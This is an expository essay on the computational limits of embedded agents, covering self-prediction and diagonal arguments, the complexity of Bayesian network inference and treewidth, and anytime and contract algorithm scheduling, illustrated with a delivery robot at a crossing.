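Suppose the machine has the right model and needs ten steps to simulate one of its own steps. At step 0, it starts computing whether its output at step 1,000 will still be null, meaning the "00" it emits until it has an answer. By step 1,000, the simulation has reached only step 100. It doesn't reach step 1,000 until the machine is at step 10,000, which is 9,000 steps after the machine could have recorded the output directly.

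Faster hardware does not help, because it speeds up the machine and its simulation equally. Starting from a saved copy of a later state does not help either. If the machine begins at step 900, it needs 1,000 steps to simulate the remaining 100, so it finishes at step 1,900. Even if simulating each step took only one step, the machine would produce the answer no sooner than the event.

The simulated machine is running the same query. When the real machine reaches step 10,000, the simulated machine is at step 1,000, the machine it simulates is at step 100, the next is at step 10, and the innermost is at step 1.

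This query has a definite answer throughout, because the output at step 1,000 is an ordinary variable in the model. The machine emits "00" until it finishes, and it cannot finish before step 10,000, so an outside observer can work out without simulating anything that its output at step 1,000 must be null.

The machine can't just adopt the observer's reasoning. Suppose a faster program concludes "yes, still null" at step 20 and keeps emitting that answer. Its output at step 1,000 is then "yes" rather than null, so the answer is false. If it instead emits "no" from step 20 onward, the answer is true. The slow program's "yes" and the fast program's "no" are each correct about the machine that runs it. An agent that finds a faster way to predict itself may therefore change the behaviour it was trying to predict.

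### A query that has no answer

Wentworth then constructs a query that no amount of time would settle. The program considers the machine's first non-null output and tries to emit whichever value is less likely:

s = the smallest t for which Oₜ is not "00"

answer = whichever of "10" and "11" has the lower probability of being the output at step s

Suppose the program uses no random bits, finishes its calculation and emits "11". According to the model, the first non-null output is "11" with probability 1. The less likely value is "10", so the program should have emitted that instead. If it emits "10", the same reasoning requires "11". A program that reasons correctly can therefore never finish. It emits "00" forever, so there is no smallest t with a non-null output, and s does not exist.

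An observer with unlimited computing power could inspect the whole endless sequence and find "00" at every step, but would still have no answer, just as nobody can name the smallest even prime above 2. Wentworth concludes that the problem lies in the query, not the model. Any query about a specific variable, such as the output at step 1,000, remains well defined, though it may take a long time to answer.

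This diagnosis seems correct, but it is of limited help to an agent. The phrase "my first non-null output" is a natural way for an agent to refer to its own decision, but whether it refers to anything depends on whether the program halts, and no general method can determine that. An agent may not be able to tell in advance which of its queries about itself are undefined and which are only slow.

### Randomising

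The machine can also avoid the contradiction by using its random bits to output "10" or "11", each with probability one half. Neither value is then less likely than the other, so either is an acceptable answer. The machine halts, s exists, and the query is well defined. Wentworth notes that an ordinary probabilistic reasoning program would not behave like this, and that finding one that did would let an agent handle more queries.

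Game theorists resolve similar conflicts in the same way, by randomising. In rock-paper-scissors, if each player could predict the other's move and respond to it, no pair of definite predictions could be right. If both players choose each move with probability one third, each can predict the other's probabilities correctly and neither gains by changing strategy. Demski and Garrabrant describe reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about machines with the same device. The oracles avoid contradiction by randomising exactly when a definite answer would make itself false.

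An agent can hold consistent beliefs about its own probabilities if it is slightly unsure what they are. Consider the statement "you assign this statement a probability below 30 per cent". If the agent assigns it 29 per cent, the statement is true, and if it assigns 30 per cent, the statement is false, so no assignment is consistent for an agent that knows its own probabilities exactly. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes Paul Christiano's proposal, which allows the agent a very small uncertainty about them. The agent then assigns the statement almost exactly 30 per cent, and believes there is about a 30 per cent chance that this probability is slightly below 30 per cent and a 70 per cent chance that it is slightly above. A fixed-point theorem implies that a consistent assignment exists.

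None of this gives a machine with a deadline a method for deciding what to do. The fixed-point argument proves that suitable probabilities exist but doesn't provide a way to compute them, and the reflective-oracle approach assumes agents with unlimited processing power. Wentworth suspects, based on how game theory works, that a self-embedded model can support efficient answers to a whole class of optimization queries, but he says it is unclear how to set up the queries so that the algorithm is correct and always halts.

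### Asking about actions the agent will not take

Optimization queries are troublesome because the agent's own choice is now a variable in its model. To compare braking with driving on, the robot needs the probability of a collision given each action. Suppose it has already worked out that it will brake. Then the probability of driving on is 0, and

P(collision | drive on) = P(collision and drive on) / P(drive on) = 0 / 0

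which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant point out that knowing one's own behaviour leads to this error under ordinary Bayesian conditioning. The clunc operator offers one repair. The robot can override the action variable, set it to "drive on", and compute the consequences from there, whatever its program would really have done. The repair is incomplete if a second robot with the same program is approaching the crossing, because overriding one robot's action leaves the other's unchanged, and it is not obvious that it should.

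An agent that reasons by logical proof can make a kind of error that extra time makes worse. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent that knows its own program can take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill. It searches for a proof that one choice leads to more money than the other. If it finds a proof that favours the 5-dollar bill, it takes that bill. Otherwise, it takes the 10-dollar bill.

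Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the 5. The first half of S would then be true, and so would the second, because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of a statement would make that statement true, it can prove the statement. So a proof of S exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the 5 dollars. The agent would take the 10 if a short enough deadline ended the search first.

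### Defeating any fast predictor

Setting a time limit removes the undefined case. The query "what is my first non-null output before step 10,000, if there is one?" always has an answer, which may be "none". A method faster than simulation, if one exists, could give the machine such answers while they are still useful.

Suppose someone proposes a fast predictor, F. Given any program and a number N, F is supposed to determine in fewer than N steps whether the program will output "one" by step N. We can write a program that defeats F as follows:

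1. Obtain the program's own description, as the recursion theorem allows.
2. Run F on that description, with N = 1,000.
3. If F predicts "one", output "zero". Otherwise, output "one".

Suppose the first and last of these together take 50 steps. If F returns its prediction after 600 steps, the program produces its output at step 650, and the prediction is wrong. F can be right about this program only if it takes more than 950 steps, so that the program outputs nothing by step 1,000. F then saves at most 50 steps compared with waiting to see what happens.

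Adding this program to F as a special case would not solve the problem, because the modified F is a new predictor, and the same construction produces another program on which it fails.

In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) proves a general version of this result. He considers deciders, which are machines that answer yes or no to a numbered problem, and gives each a time limit T that depends on the length of its input. If a decider hasn't answered by the limit, its answer counts as "no", so every query gets an answer.

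Lloyd's diagonal argument uses a table of answers, with one row for each decider and one column for each problem. Suppose some method could predict every entry within time T. A new decider could use that method to answer each problem k with the opposite of the kth decider's answer, reversing the table's diagonal. It would also finish within T, so it would have its own row in the table. But in the column with the same number as that row, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. Any general method of prediction must therefore sometimes take longer than T.

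Lloyd cites a result by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns that a machine can compute the reversed diagonal in a number of steps of order T². A machine can therefore find the answer, but too late for the decider to use it. Lloyd extends the argument to deciders that can simulate others, including themselves, and concludes that "It is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself."

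### Programs that are easy to predict

Lloyd claims more than he proves when he writes that nobody can take a short cut through a decision-making process, and that a predictor needs on average at least as much effort as the decider. His diagonal argument shows that no general method of prediction is fast on every decision. It does not cover the average case or rule out predicting a particular decider quickly.

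Lloyd's own paper contains a good counterexample. Lloyd recalls that he used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time, feeling that he might order anything. He always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife knew that he would. She could predict his order without a general method for predicting deciders.

Many programs are easy to predict. If a program counts to a billion and then outputs "one", anyone who reads it can tell what it will output without counting. Physics has similar shortcuts. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) gives the example of astronomers who use Kepler's laws to predict the orbit of a gas planet without following its molecules. Other systems seem to have no shortcut, a property that Stephen Wolfram named computational irreducibility.

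Researchers don't yet know how common irreducible programs are. One formal definition counts a function as irreducible if every efficient machine that computes its nth value essentially has to compute all the earlier values first, but Krumm and Müller note that it is unclear how many functions meet this definition. They conjecture that any universal machine, one that can reproduce the output of every other machine, must simulate most of those machines step by step. They try several ways to make the conjecture precise but do not settle whether it is true. Even if it is, it would allow exceptions, and an agent's designer can choose to build one.

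Lloyd acknowledges that better algorithms can predict with lower and lower failure rates, though each must sometimes fail. He also cites work showing that relatively few short programs run for a very long time and then halt. An agent can therefore run a short program for a while and, if it hasn't halted, guess that it never will.

The programs that defeat a predictor run it and reverse its answer, which a delivery robot has no reason to do. To predict whether its braking calculation will finish within a tenth of a second, the robot could count the objects in view and look up how long similar calculations took. This estimate would sometimes be wrong, but it would take far less time than the calculation itself. The diagonal argument matters in practice when something else at the crossing can anticipate the robot's choice and gains by making that choice wrong. Demski and Garrabrant's example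 is a map of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and then build the road differently to prove it wrong.

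## Why an exact answer can take too long

If a network has n hidden yes-or-no variables, which the program cannot observe, its full table has 2ⁿ rows to add up. At a billion rows per second, the robot can add up 100 million rows in its tenth of a second. That is enough for 26 hidden variables (about 67 million rows) but not for 27 (about 134 million). With 40, the sum takes about 18 minutes.

Faster hardware helps only a little. A computer a thousand times as fast could add up 100 billion rows before the deadline, which raises the limit from 26 variables to 36. If the model uses five yes-or-no variables for each pedestrian, the faster computer can handle two more pedestrians.

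Adding row by row is seldom the best method, but a connection between probability and logic gives strong evidence that no method is fast on every network.

### NP-hard, #P and PP

The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some assignment of values to those variables. A program can check one assignment quickly, but a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments.

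NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Satisfiability is NP-complete. Most complexity theorists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

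The related class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains counting problems, such as finding how many assignments make a formula true. PP contains majority problems, such as deciding whether more than half of the assignments make it true.

Deciding whether more than half of a formula's assignments satisfy it (a majority problem) is at least as hard as deciding whether any assignment does. Kwisthout (2011), in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, shows this by turning any formula into a new one, "the formula is true or y is true", where y is a new variable. Every assignment with y true satisfies the new formula, and these are exactly half of all assignments. More than half therefore satisfy it exactly when at least one assignment satisfies the original formula. A program that could answer majority questions could decide satisfiability with a single question.

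### Hiding a formula in a network

Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that exact inference is NP-hard. This is because a network can encode a satisfiability problem, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*. In a simple encoding from Kwisthout's survey, each logical variable becomes a fair coin, and each logical operator becomes a variable whose probability table is the operator's truth table.

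Consider this formula, which has three clauses:

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)

The network has three coins, a variable for each clause, and a conjunction variable that is "yes" when all three clauses are true. The coins determine the values of all the other variables.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Clause that fails | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | first | no |
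| false | false | true | first | no |
| false | true | false | none | yes |
| false | true | true | third | no |
| true | false | false | second | no |
| true | false | true | none | yes |
| true | true | false | second | no |
| true | true | true | third | no |

Each row has probability 1/8, so the conjunction has probability 2/8, or 0.25. In general, its probability is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. It is above zero only if the formula is satisfiable, and above one half only if a majority of assignments satisfy it. Multiplying it by 2ⁿ gives the number of satisfying assignments. A fast method for computing this probability would therefore solve all three kinds of problem.

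The proof combines the clauses through a chain of "and" variables with two parents each, which keeps the network's size proportional to the formula's length. If a single variable had every clause as a parent, a formula with 50 clauses would require a table with 2⁵⁰ rows, and just writing down the network would take time exponential in the number of clauses.

Later work showed more precisely that deciding whether a conditional probability exceeds a given threshold is PP-complete, meaning it is in PP and as hard as any other problem in PP. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, also cite a proof that one version of inference is #P-complete.

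Cooper's theorem applies to a method that must handle any network and any set of observed variables. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* stresses this condition and adds that inference takes much less computation for some classes of network.

### Settling for an approximate answer

If a formula has 100 variables and one satisfying assignment, the conjunction has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. No robot needs to distinguish that from zero, so it would be natural to hope that inference becomes easy once we allow a small error. Dagum and Luby (1993), in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard*, proved that in general it does not. Their theorem covers two ways of measuring the error, which Huggins defines as follows for a true probability p and an estimate V:

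- absolute error: p − ε ≤ V ≤ p + ε
- relative error: p / (1 + ε) ≤ V ≤ p(1 + ε)

A guarantee on relative error is hard to provide because it requires the estimate V to be 0 when the true probability p is 0 and positive when p is positive. Any estimate of the conjunction's probability with this guarantee therefore shows whether the formula is satisfiable, even with no evidence.

How hard it is to approximate a probability to within a given absolute error depends on whether there is evidence. Without evidence, a program can simulate the network many times and count how often the event occurs. *Probabilistic Parameterized Polynomial Time* (Donselaar, 2018) uses this method to place the problem in a tractable class when the permitted error is fixed. Conditioning on evidence can turn a tiny difference in probability into a large one.

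To see how, take a formula with n variables and add a coin Y and n + 10 spare coins. A detector goes off if Y is heads and the formula is true, or if Y is tails and all the spare coins are heads. The query is the probability that Y is heads, given that the detector has gone off.

If no assignment satisfies the formula, Y must be tails, so the probability of heads is 0. If at least one does, heads has a probability of at least ½ × 2⁻ⁿ before normalizing, while tails has ½ × 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹⁰, which is at least 1,024 times smaller. The normalized probability of heads is then at least 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999. Even an estimate that is off by as much as 0.49 would therefore show whether the formula is satisfiable.

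| | No evidence | At least one observed variable |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error below one half | Fast, by random simulation | NP-hard |
| Relative error | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Huggins reports that Dagum and Luby showed that no polynomial-time randomised method can meet either guarantee with high probability on every network, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised method, which few complexity theorists expect.

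However, the construction relies on truth tables, whose entries are all 0 or 1. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, state that the hardness result holds for networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. Huggins describes their positive result for other networks, which depends on the ratio of the highest to the lowest conditional probability for each value of each variable. If the largest of these ratios grows no faster than a polynomial in the network's size, a randomised method can meet a guarantee on relative error in polynomial time. In the robot's first network, the probability of an alarm ranges from 0.01 to 0.90, so the ratio is 90. The ratio is infinite for a truth table because the lowest probability is 0.

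The number of observations must also stay small, because many mild observations can together have the same effect as an extreme one. Suppose each observation has a probability of 3/4 in one state of the world and 1/2 in another. A hundred such observations favour the first state by a factor of 1.5¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁷.

Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, were thinking of medical systems, which often have to recommend a treatment quickly. They measured how strongly each variable depends on its parents and multiplied the results. When this product grows only polynomially with the size of the network, their approximation runs in polynomial time, although exact inference on such networks remains NP-hard. This is good evidence that approximation can be faster in principle, but the condition is hard to meet. The robot's single alarm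 gives a product of 90, and 30 similar alarms would give 90³⁰, or about 4 × 10⁵⁸.

### Eliminating variables one at a time

Exact inference can be very fast when the network has the right shape. Suppose the robot models whether a pedestrian is in its lane at each of 30 camera frames. A pedestrian in the lane is still there in the next frame with probability 0.9, and one steps into an empty lane with probability 0.02. The full table for 30 frames has more than a billion rows. But if the probability at the first frame is 0.1, then at the second it is

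0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.108

and at the third it is 0.108 × 0.9 + 0.892 × 0.02, or about 0.115. The program reaches frame 30 after 29 such steps, with 58 multiplications in all. At each step it sums over one frame and never needs to consider that frame again.

Variable elimination works because ab + ac = a(b + c), so a program can add up the terms that involve one variable before it multiplies by the rest. To eliminate a variable, the program multiplies together all the tables that include it, sums over the variable's values, and puts the resulting table back with the others. The new table covers every variable that shared a table with the eliminated one, and each additional yes-or-no variable doubles its size.

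The order of elimination can greatly affect the size of the tables the program has to build. Suppose rain affects 20 on/off sensors. If the program eliminates the sensors first, each leaves a table with two entries, one for rain and one for no rain. If it eliminates rain first, it has to build a table over all 20 sensors, with 1,048,576 entries.

Treewidth measures how well a program can do with the best elimination order. It is defined on a graph with a line between every two variables that appear in the same table. Eliminating a variable removes it from the graph and joins all its remaining neighbours to each other. The width of an order is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when the program eliminates it. The treewidth is the smallest width over all possible orders.

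Treewidth is, roughly, low when the variables form small clusters with few links between them. The chain of camera frames has treewidth 1. The robot's network of pedestrian, glare and alarm has treewidth 2, as does a seven-variable network for diagnosing brain tumours in Kwisthout's survey. A square grid with g variables on each side has treewidth g.

With yes-or-no variables, elimination in the best order takes at most about

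(number of variables) × 2^(treewidth + 1)

operations. For a model with 1,000 variables, at a billion operations per second, this gives:

| Treewidth | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 million | 0.002 seconds |
| 15 | 66 million | 0.07 seconds |
| 20 | 2.1 billion | 2 seconds |
| 30 | 2.1 trillion | 36 minutes |

The robot can query a model with 1,000 variables before its deadline if the model's treewidth is at most about 15, even though the full table would have about 10³⁰¹ rows. Finding the best order in which to eliminate the variables is NP-hard, but the order depends only on the network's structure, so a designer can look for a good one before the robot sets out.

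Kwisthout and colleagues report that engineers commonly follow a rule of thumb of giving each variable only a few parents. The rule helps, but it doesn't guarantee a low treewidth. Suppose a robot divides the ground ahead into a 30-by-30 grid of cells, and the state of each cell depends directly on the cell above it and the cell to its left. No variable has more than two parents, but the treewidth is at least 30, so elimination has to build a table with at least a billion entries.

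### Whether some other structure would do

Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2008), in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, asked whether any other property of a network's graph could keep inference fast as the treewidth grows. They considered the easiest graph of each treewidth and required the method to work for any numbers in the tables. They concluded that even on these graphs, inference time must grow faster than any fixed power of the treewidth.

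The proof shows how to hide a logic problem in any graph with high treewidth:

1. Start with a version of satisfiability that remains NP-complete when its graph can be drawn on a flat page with no lines crossing.
2. Fit that graph into a large enough grid, by deleting some of the grid's lines and points and merging others.
3. Fit the grid into the high-treewidth graph in the same way.
4. Choose the tables to match. A table filled with 1s has no effect, which deletes a line. A table with a 0 wherever two variables differ forces them to be equal, which merges them.

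The argument assumes a slightly stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, in which programs may use different built-in help for each input size. It also needs the graph's treewidth to be at most polynomial in the size of the grid. In 2008 this had been proved only for graphs that can be drawn without crossing lines, but Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved it in general.

Kwisthout and colleagues proved a similar result for Bayesian networks, assuming that the time needed to solve satisfiability grows exponentially with the number of variables. They showed that inference on arbitrary networks must take time nearly exponential in the treewidth, even if the only question is whether a probability is above zero. An algorithm that accepts only networks with some special structure might still be faster. Their proof also allows variables to have any number of values, whereas Chandrasekaran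 and colleagues needed only two.

Elimination also uses a lot of memory. At 8 bytes per entry, a table over 30 yes-or-no variables needs more than 8 gigabytes. Adding up the full table row by row needs almost no memory, since the program can discard each row after adding it, but it takes exponential time. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) gives reason to think that no method avoids both problems. If a recent conjecture about memory holds, any method whose running time is polynomial for each fixed width must use more memory than any fixed power of the network's size can bound across all widths.

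The result depends on variables having many possible values. For example, a table over five position variables with 100 settings each has 10 billion entries. When the variables are yes-or-no and the treewidth is small, ordinary elimination takes little time and memory.

### Why choosing is harder than calculating

The query that matters most to an agent is which action to take. For a single decision with few options, answering it takes little more computation than finding a probability. We can rescale the robot's utilities so that a collision is 0, braking is 0.98, and driving on through an empty lane is 1. We then treat each utility as the probability of a fictitious event called "success". The robot needs two probability queries, one for each action. After an alarm, success has probability 0.98 if the robot brakes and about 0.46 if it drives on. Cooper's *A Method for Using Belief Networks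 as Influence Diagrams* likewise showed how to solve decision problems with ordinary inference algorithms.

A query takes longer when the agent has to choose many things at once. The simplest case is finding the most probable explanation, which means choosing a value for every unobserved variable. Shimony (1994) proved in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* that this is NP-hard even when the size of the network's description is only proportional to the number of variables. By the standards of complexity theory, however, it is probably easier than computing a conditional probability, because a program can check whether a proposed explanation beats a given threshold by multiplying one table entry per variable, without adding anything up.

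Suppose the robot must commit in advance to a plan of k actions. For each of the 2ᵏ possible sequences, it has to sum over everything it does not know to find the probability of success. Kwisthout's survey calls this form of problem CondMAP. The task is to decide whether some assignment to the chosen variables gives the evidence a probability above a threshold. CondMAP is complete for the class NP^PP, which contains the problems that a program could solve by guessing an answer and checking it with a device that settles PP questions instantly.

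These queries can take too long even when the network has low treewidth, because the program can no longer eliminate the variables in whatever order is fastest. It has to finish all the sums before it starts to choose values. In the robot's first network, summing over glare and then choosing the likelier value for the pedestrian gives a maximum of 0.087. Choosing separately for each value of glare and then summing gives a different quantity, 0.063 + 0.0675 = 0.1305.

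In a chain of 30 hidden variables, each with one chosen variable attached, any single probability is quick to compute because the graph is a tree. But eliminating all the hidden variables first links the chosen ones together and leaves a table over all 30 of them, which has about a billion entries if they are binary. Kwisthout reports that CondMAP remains NP-complete even on polytrees, which are networks with at most one path between any two variables. Probabilities are easy to compute on polytrees if each variable has few parents.

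Accepting a slightly worse choice does not remove the problem in general. Finding a good enough explanation is NP-hard, for any reasonable definition of "good enough", just as finding the best one is. Kwisthout therefore criticises cognitive scientists who concede that finding the best explanation is NP-hard but assume that the mind approximates it. *Treewidth and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations* describes finding the most probable values of a chosen set of variables, given the evidence, as notoriously intractable, both to solve exactly and to approximate.

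### Planning when observations arrive along the way

A real robot can slow down, look again and then decide, so its plan must specify what to do after each possible series of readings. With two actions and a yes-or-no reading after each step, a three-step plan contains seven choices: one at the start, two after the first reading and four after the second. That makes 2⁷ = 128 possible plans. With five steps there are about 2 billion, and with ten there are about 10³⁰⁸.

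Theorists call this planning under partial observation, and it is harder than planning a fixed sequence. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that it is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including all of NP, PP and NP^PP. Planning is hard here because choice and chance alternate. The agent has to judge each action by averaging over the readings that may follow, and the value of each reading depends on the best next action, which has to be judged the same way. In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that some of these questions are undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited. For example, no program can always determine whether a plan exists that succeeds with more than a given probability.

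If the agent can observe the whole state of the world, planning takes polynomial time in the number of states. This can still take too long, because a model with just 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states.

An exact answer is harder to compute when the agent faces an opponent. Kwisthout analyses a problem in which the agent sets some variables, an opponent then sets others to make the outcome as unlikely as possible, and chance determines the rest. This problem is complete for a complexity class that theorists believe is larger than NP^PP.

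### How rare are the hard cases?

These theorems concern worst cases. They show that any fast method will fail on some networks, given certain numbers in their tables, but not how often an agent will encounter such networks. Exact inference runs quickly on many of the networks that people use.

An exact answer can take less time than the worst case, partly because designers tend to choose models with low treewidth whose variables have few parents. The hardness proofs rely on zeros in the probability tables, but zeros often speed up a search because the program can skip every combination that contains one. Clear evidence can also help. Kwisthout discusses a model of how people infer each other's goals from their actions. The problem is hard in general when someone may have many goals at once, but becomes tractable if one combination of goals is highly probable. Chandrasekaran and colleagues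 acknowledge that their proof lets the tables contain any numbers, and say that hardness results for more restricted tables would be useful.

An embedded agent nevertheless has reasons to expect hard cases, one being that its model has to describe a changing world. Suppose there are 30 road users at the crossing, and each reacts to the two nearest. At any one moment, the model has only a few links per road user. But after one step, neighbours have been influenced by some of the same earlier movements, and after enough steps, so has every pair. An exact summary of what the robot knows about the present then generally requires a single table over all 30 road users, even if they started out independent.

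An exact answer can also take too long because the world contains computers. Wentworth's modelling language can describe a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers, and could just as easily describe one that multiplies them. Running such a model forwards takes little computation. Finding which two prime numbers went in, given their product, means factoring it, and nobody has found a polynomial-time method for that on an ordinary computer. Widely used encryption methods rely on this difficulty. An agent that intercepts an encrypted message may have a complete and correct model of how the sender produced it and still be unable to compute which original message is most probable.

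Choosing the most probable values of some variables while summing over others can be hard even when the variables are very noisy. Kwisthout cites a proof by Park and Darwiche that this problem remains NP^PP-complete when every probability in the network is within a tiny distance of one half, even with no evidence and only two layers of variables. Huggins concludes from the results on extreme probabilities that near-certainty makes inference hard and that inference is tractable when the variables are really random. This may hold for computing a probability, but it does not hold for this problem.

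Deadlines also make rare cases matter more. A robot that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If its calculation runs over time in one case in 10,000, the robot will use its fallback action three or four times an hour. This is most likely to happen at crowded crossings, where its model has the most variables.

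## Approximate answers that improve with time

If variable elimination misses its deadline, it leaves the robot with half-combined tables and no estimate of the probability that a pedestrian is in the lane. The robot would do better with a program that had a rough answer after a hundredth of a second and used the remaining time to improve it.

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, introduced the term "anytime algorithms" for programs that an agent can suspend and resume with almost no overhead, that give some answer whenever they are stopped, and whose answers improve with time in a well-behaved way. Their example is a robot beside a conveyor belt. Someone behind a partition that hides part of the belt puts objects on it at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each object before it reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more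 likely it is to be right. The time available varies from object to object, so the robot needs a program that can use however much it has.

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz 2013, first presented in 1987) makes a similar case for medicine. Horvitz objects that complexity theorists measure how long an algorithm takes to finish, as if an unfinished calculation were worthless. In intensive care, a rough probability available now can be worth more than a precise one that arrives after the patient has got worse.

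### Performance profiles

A performance profile plots the quality of an algorithm's answer against its computation time. Dean and Boddy compare several shapes. With one-shot improvement, quality is zero until some fixed time and then jumps to its final value, as with the robot's exact program. With diminishing returns, quality rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly. They conclude that one-shot programs do well when the available time hardly varies and few other problems need it, and that programs that improve gradually do better in a wide range of other cases.

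Profiles also help an agent divide its time. If two objects are on the belt and both classifications have diminishing returns, the robot should at each moment work on the object whose answer is improving faster, as long as that object's deadline has not passed. A more complicated robot might pass the output of one anytime program to another, for example from vision to planning. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the control problems that arise in such systems.

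Theorists usually assume that a profile never falls. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook section *Computational Limits*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, explains that an agent can ensure this by storing the best answer so far and returning that one. To do so, the agent must be able to tell which of two answers is better. It can compare the lengths of two routes, but it can't tell which of two probability estimates is more accurate, because it doesn't know the true value. An estimate can be closer to the truth after 10 steps than after 100, so its profile rises only on average.

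Two profiles can also cross. Horvitz compares a random-simulation method with one that ignores the less important links in a model. The second improves faster at first but more slowly later, so it is the better choice when the patient suddenly becomes short of oxygen. Horvitz's curves are illustrations, not measurements. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, point out that an algorithm's profile on a particular problem is generally unknown.

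### Algorithms that must know their time in advance

Bernstein and colleagues distinguish interruptible algorithms, which can return an answer whenever someone stops them, from contract algorithms, which must know their running time before they start. One contract algorithm is the mini-bucket method, an approximate form of variable elimination. The user limits how many variables may depend on one another in any step of the calculation. A higher limit gives a better answer but takes longer. If a robot picks a limit that suits 0.1 seconds but has to act after 0.08, it may have no answer, and if it has 0.2 seconds, the extra time goes unused.

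Contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain than interruptible ones, so a way to make them interruptible would be useful. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein found a simple method in 1991. The agent runs the contract algorithm for 1 unit of time, then starts again with 2 units, then 4, then 8, and so on. When it has to act, it uses the answer from the last run that finished. The worst moment to stop is just before a run ends, because the agent has used the time but doesn't have the result yet.

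| Length of current run | Time when it ends | Last finished run, just before then | Elapsed time divided by that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

A run of length 2ᵏ ends at time 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1, and the next run ends at time 2ᵏ⁺² − 1, which is less than 4 × 2ᵏ. So once the first run is over, the last finished run always accounts for more than a quarter of the elapsed time. A processor four times as fast would therefore make up for not knowing the deadline.

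How much quality the agent loses when it has less time depends on the method's performance profile. If the running time doubles with each variable in the model, a quarter of the time is enough for a model with two fewer variables, and the answer may be hardly worse. A one-shot program, which gives no answer until it finishes, may produce nothing in a quarter of the time.

### Whether another schedule can do better

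Doubling is not the only option. Suppose each run is r times as long as the one before. Just before a run ends, the elapsed time divided by the last finished run approaches

r² / (r − 1)

as the runs get longer. This is 4.5 for r = 1.5, 4 for r = 2, and 4.5 again for r = 3. A smaller r makes the agent repeat itself too often, and a larger r makes it wait too long for the next result.

Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved that no schedule on a single processor can guarantee a factor below four, even if the lengths follow some other pattern. The proof that Bernstein and colleagues later gave is short in this case. Let Sₖ be the time when run k ends, so that run k has length Sₖ − Sₖ₋₁. We can assume that the runs get longer, since a run no longer than an earlier one adds nothing. If a schedule guarantees a factor R, then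 just before run k + 1 ends,

Sₖ₊₁ ≤ R(Sₖ − Sₖ₋₁)

Write gₖ for Sₖ₊₁ / Sₖ, the factor by which the elapsed time grows. Dividing both sides by Sₖ gives

gₖ ≤ R(1 − 1/gₖ₋₁)

If R is less than 4, the right-hand side is smaller than gₖ₋₁, because g² − Rg + R is positive for every g. The growth factor therefore falls with every run. It can't fall below 1, so it must approach some limit g, which would have to satisfy g ≤ R(1 − 1/g). No such number exists, so R cannot be less than 4. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), only doubling schedules achieve a factor of four, under very mild assumptions.

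More processors do help. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the best factor with m processors is

(m + 1)^((m + 1)/m) / m

which is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.9 for four, and approaches 1 as m grows. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* gives the best factor for an agent that has several problems to solve on several processors.

An agent may also have some idea of when it will have to act. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) examined schedules that use a predicted interruption time. The factor falls to 2 if the prediction is right and is still at most 4 if it is wrong. The agent achieves this by scaling its unit of time so that a run taking up half the elapsed time ends exactly at the predicted moment.

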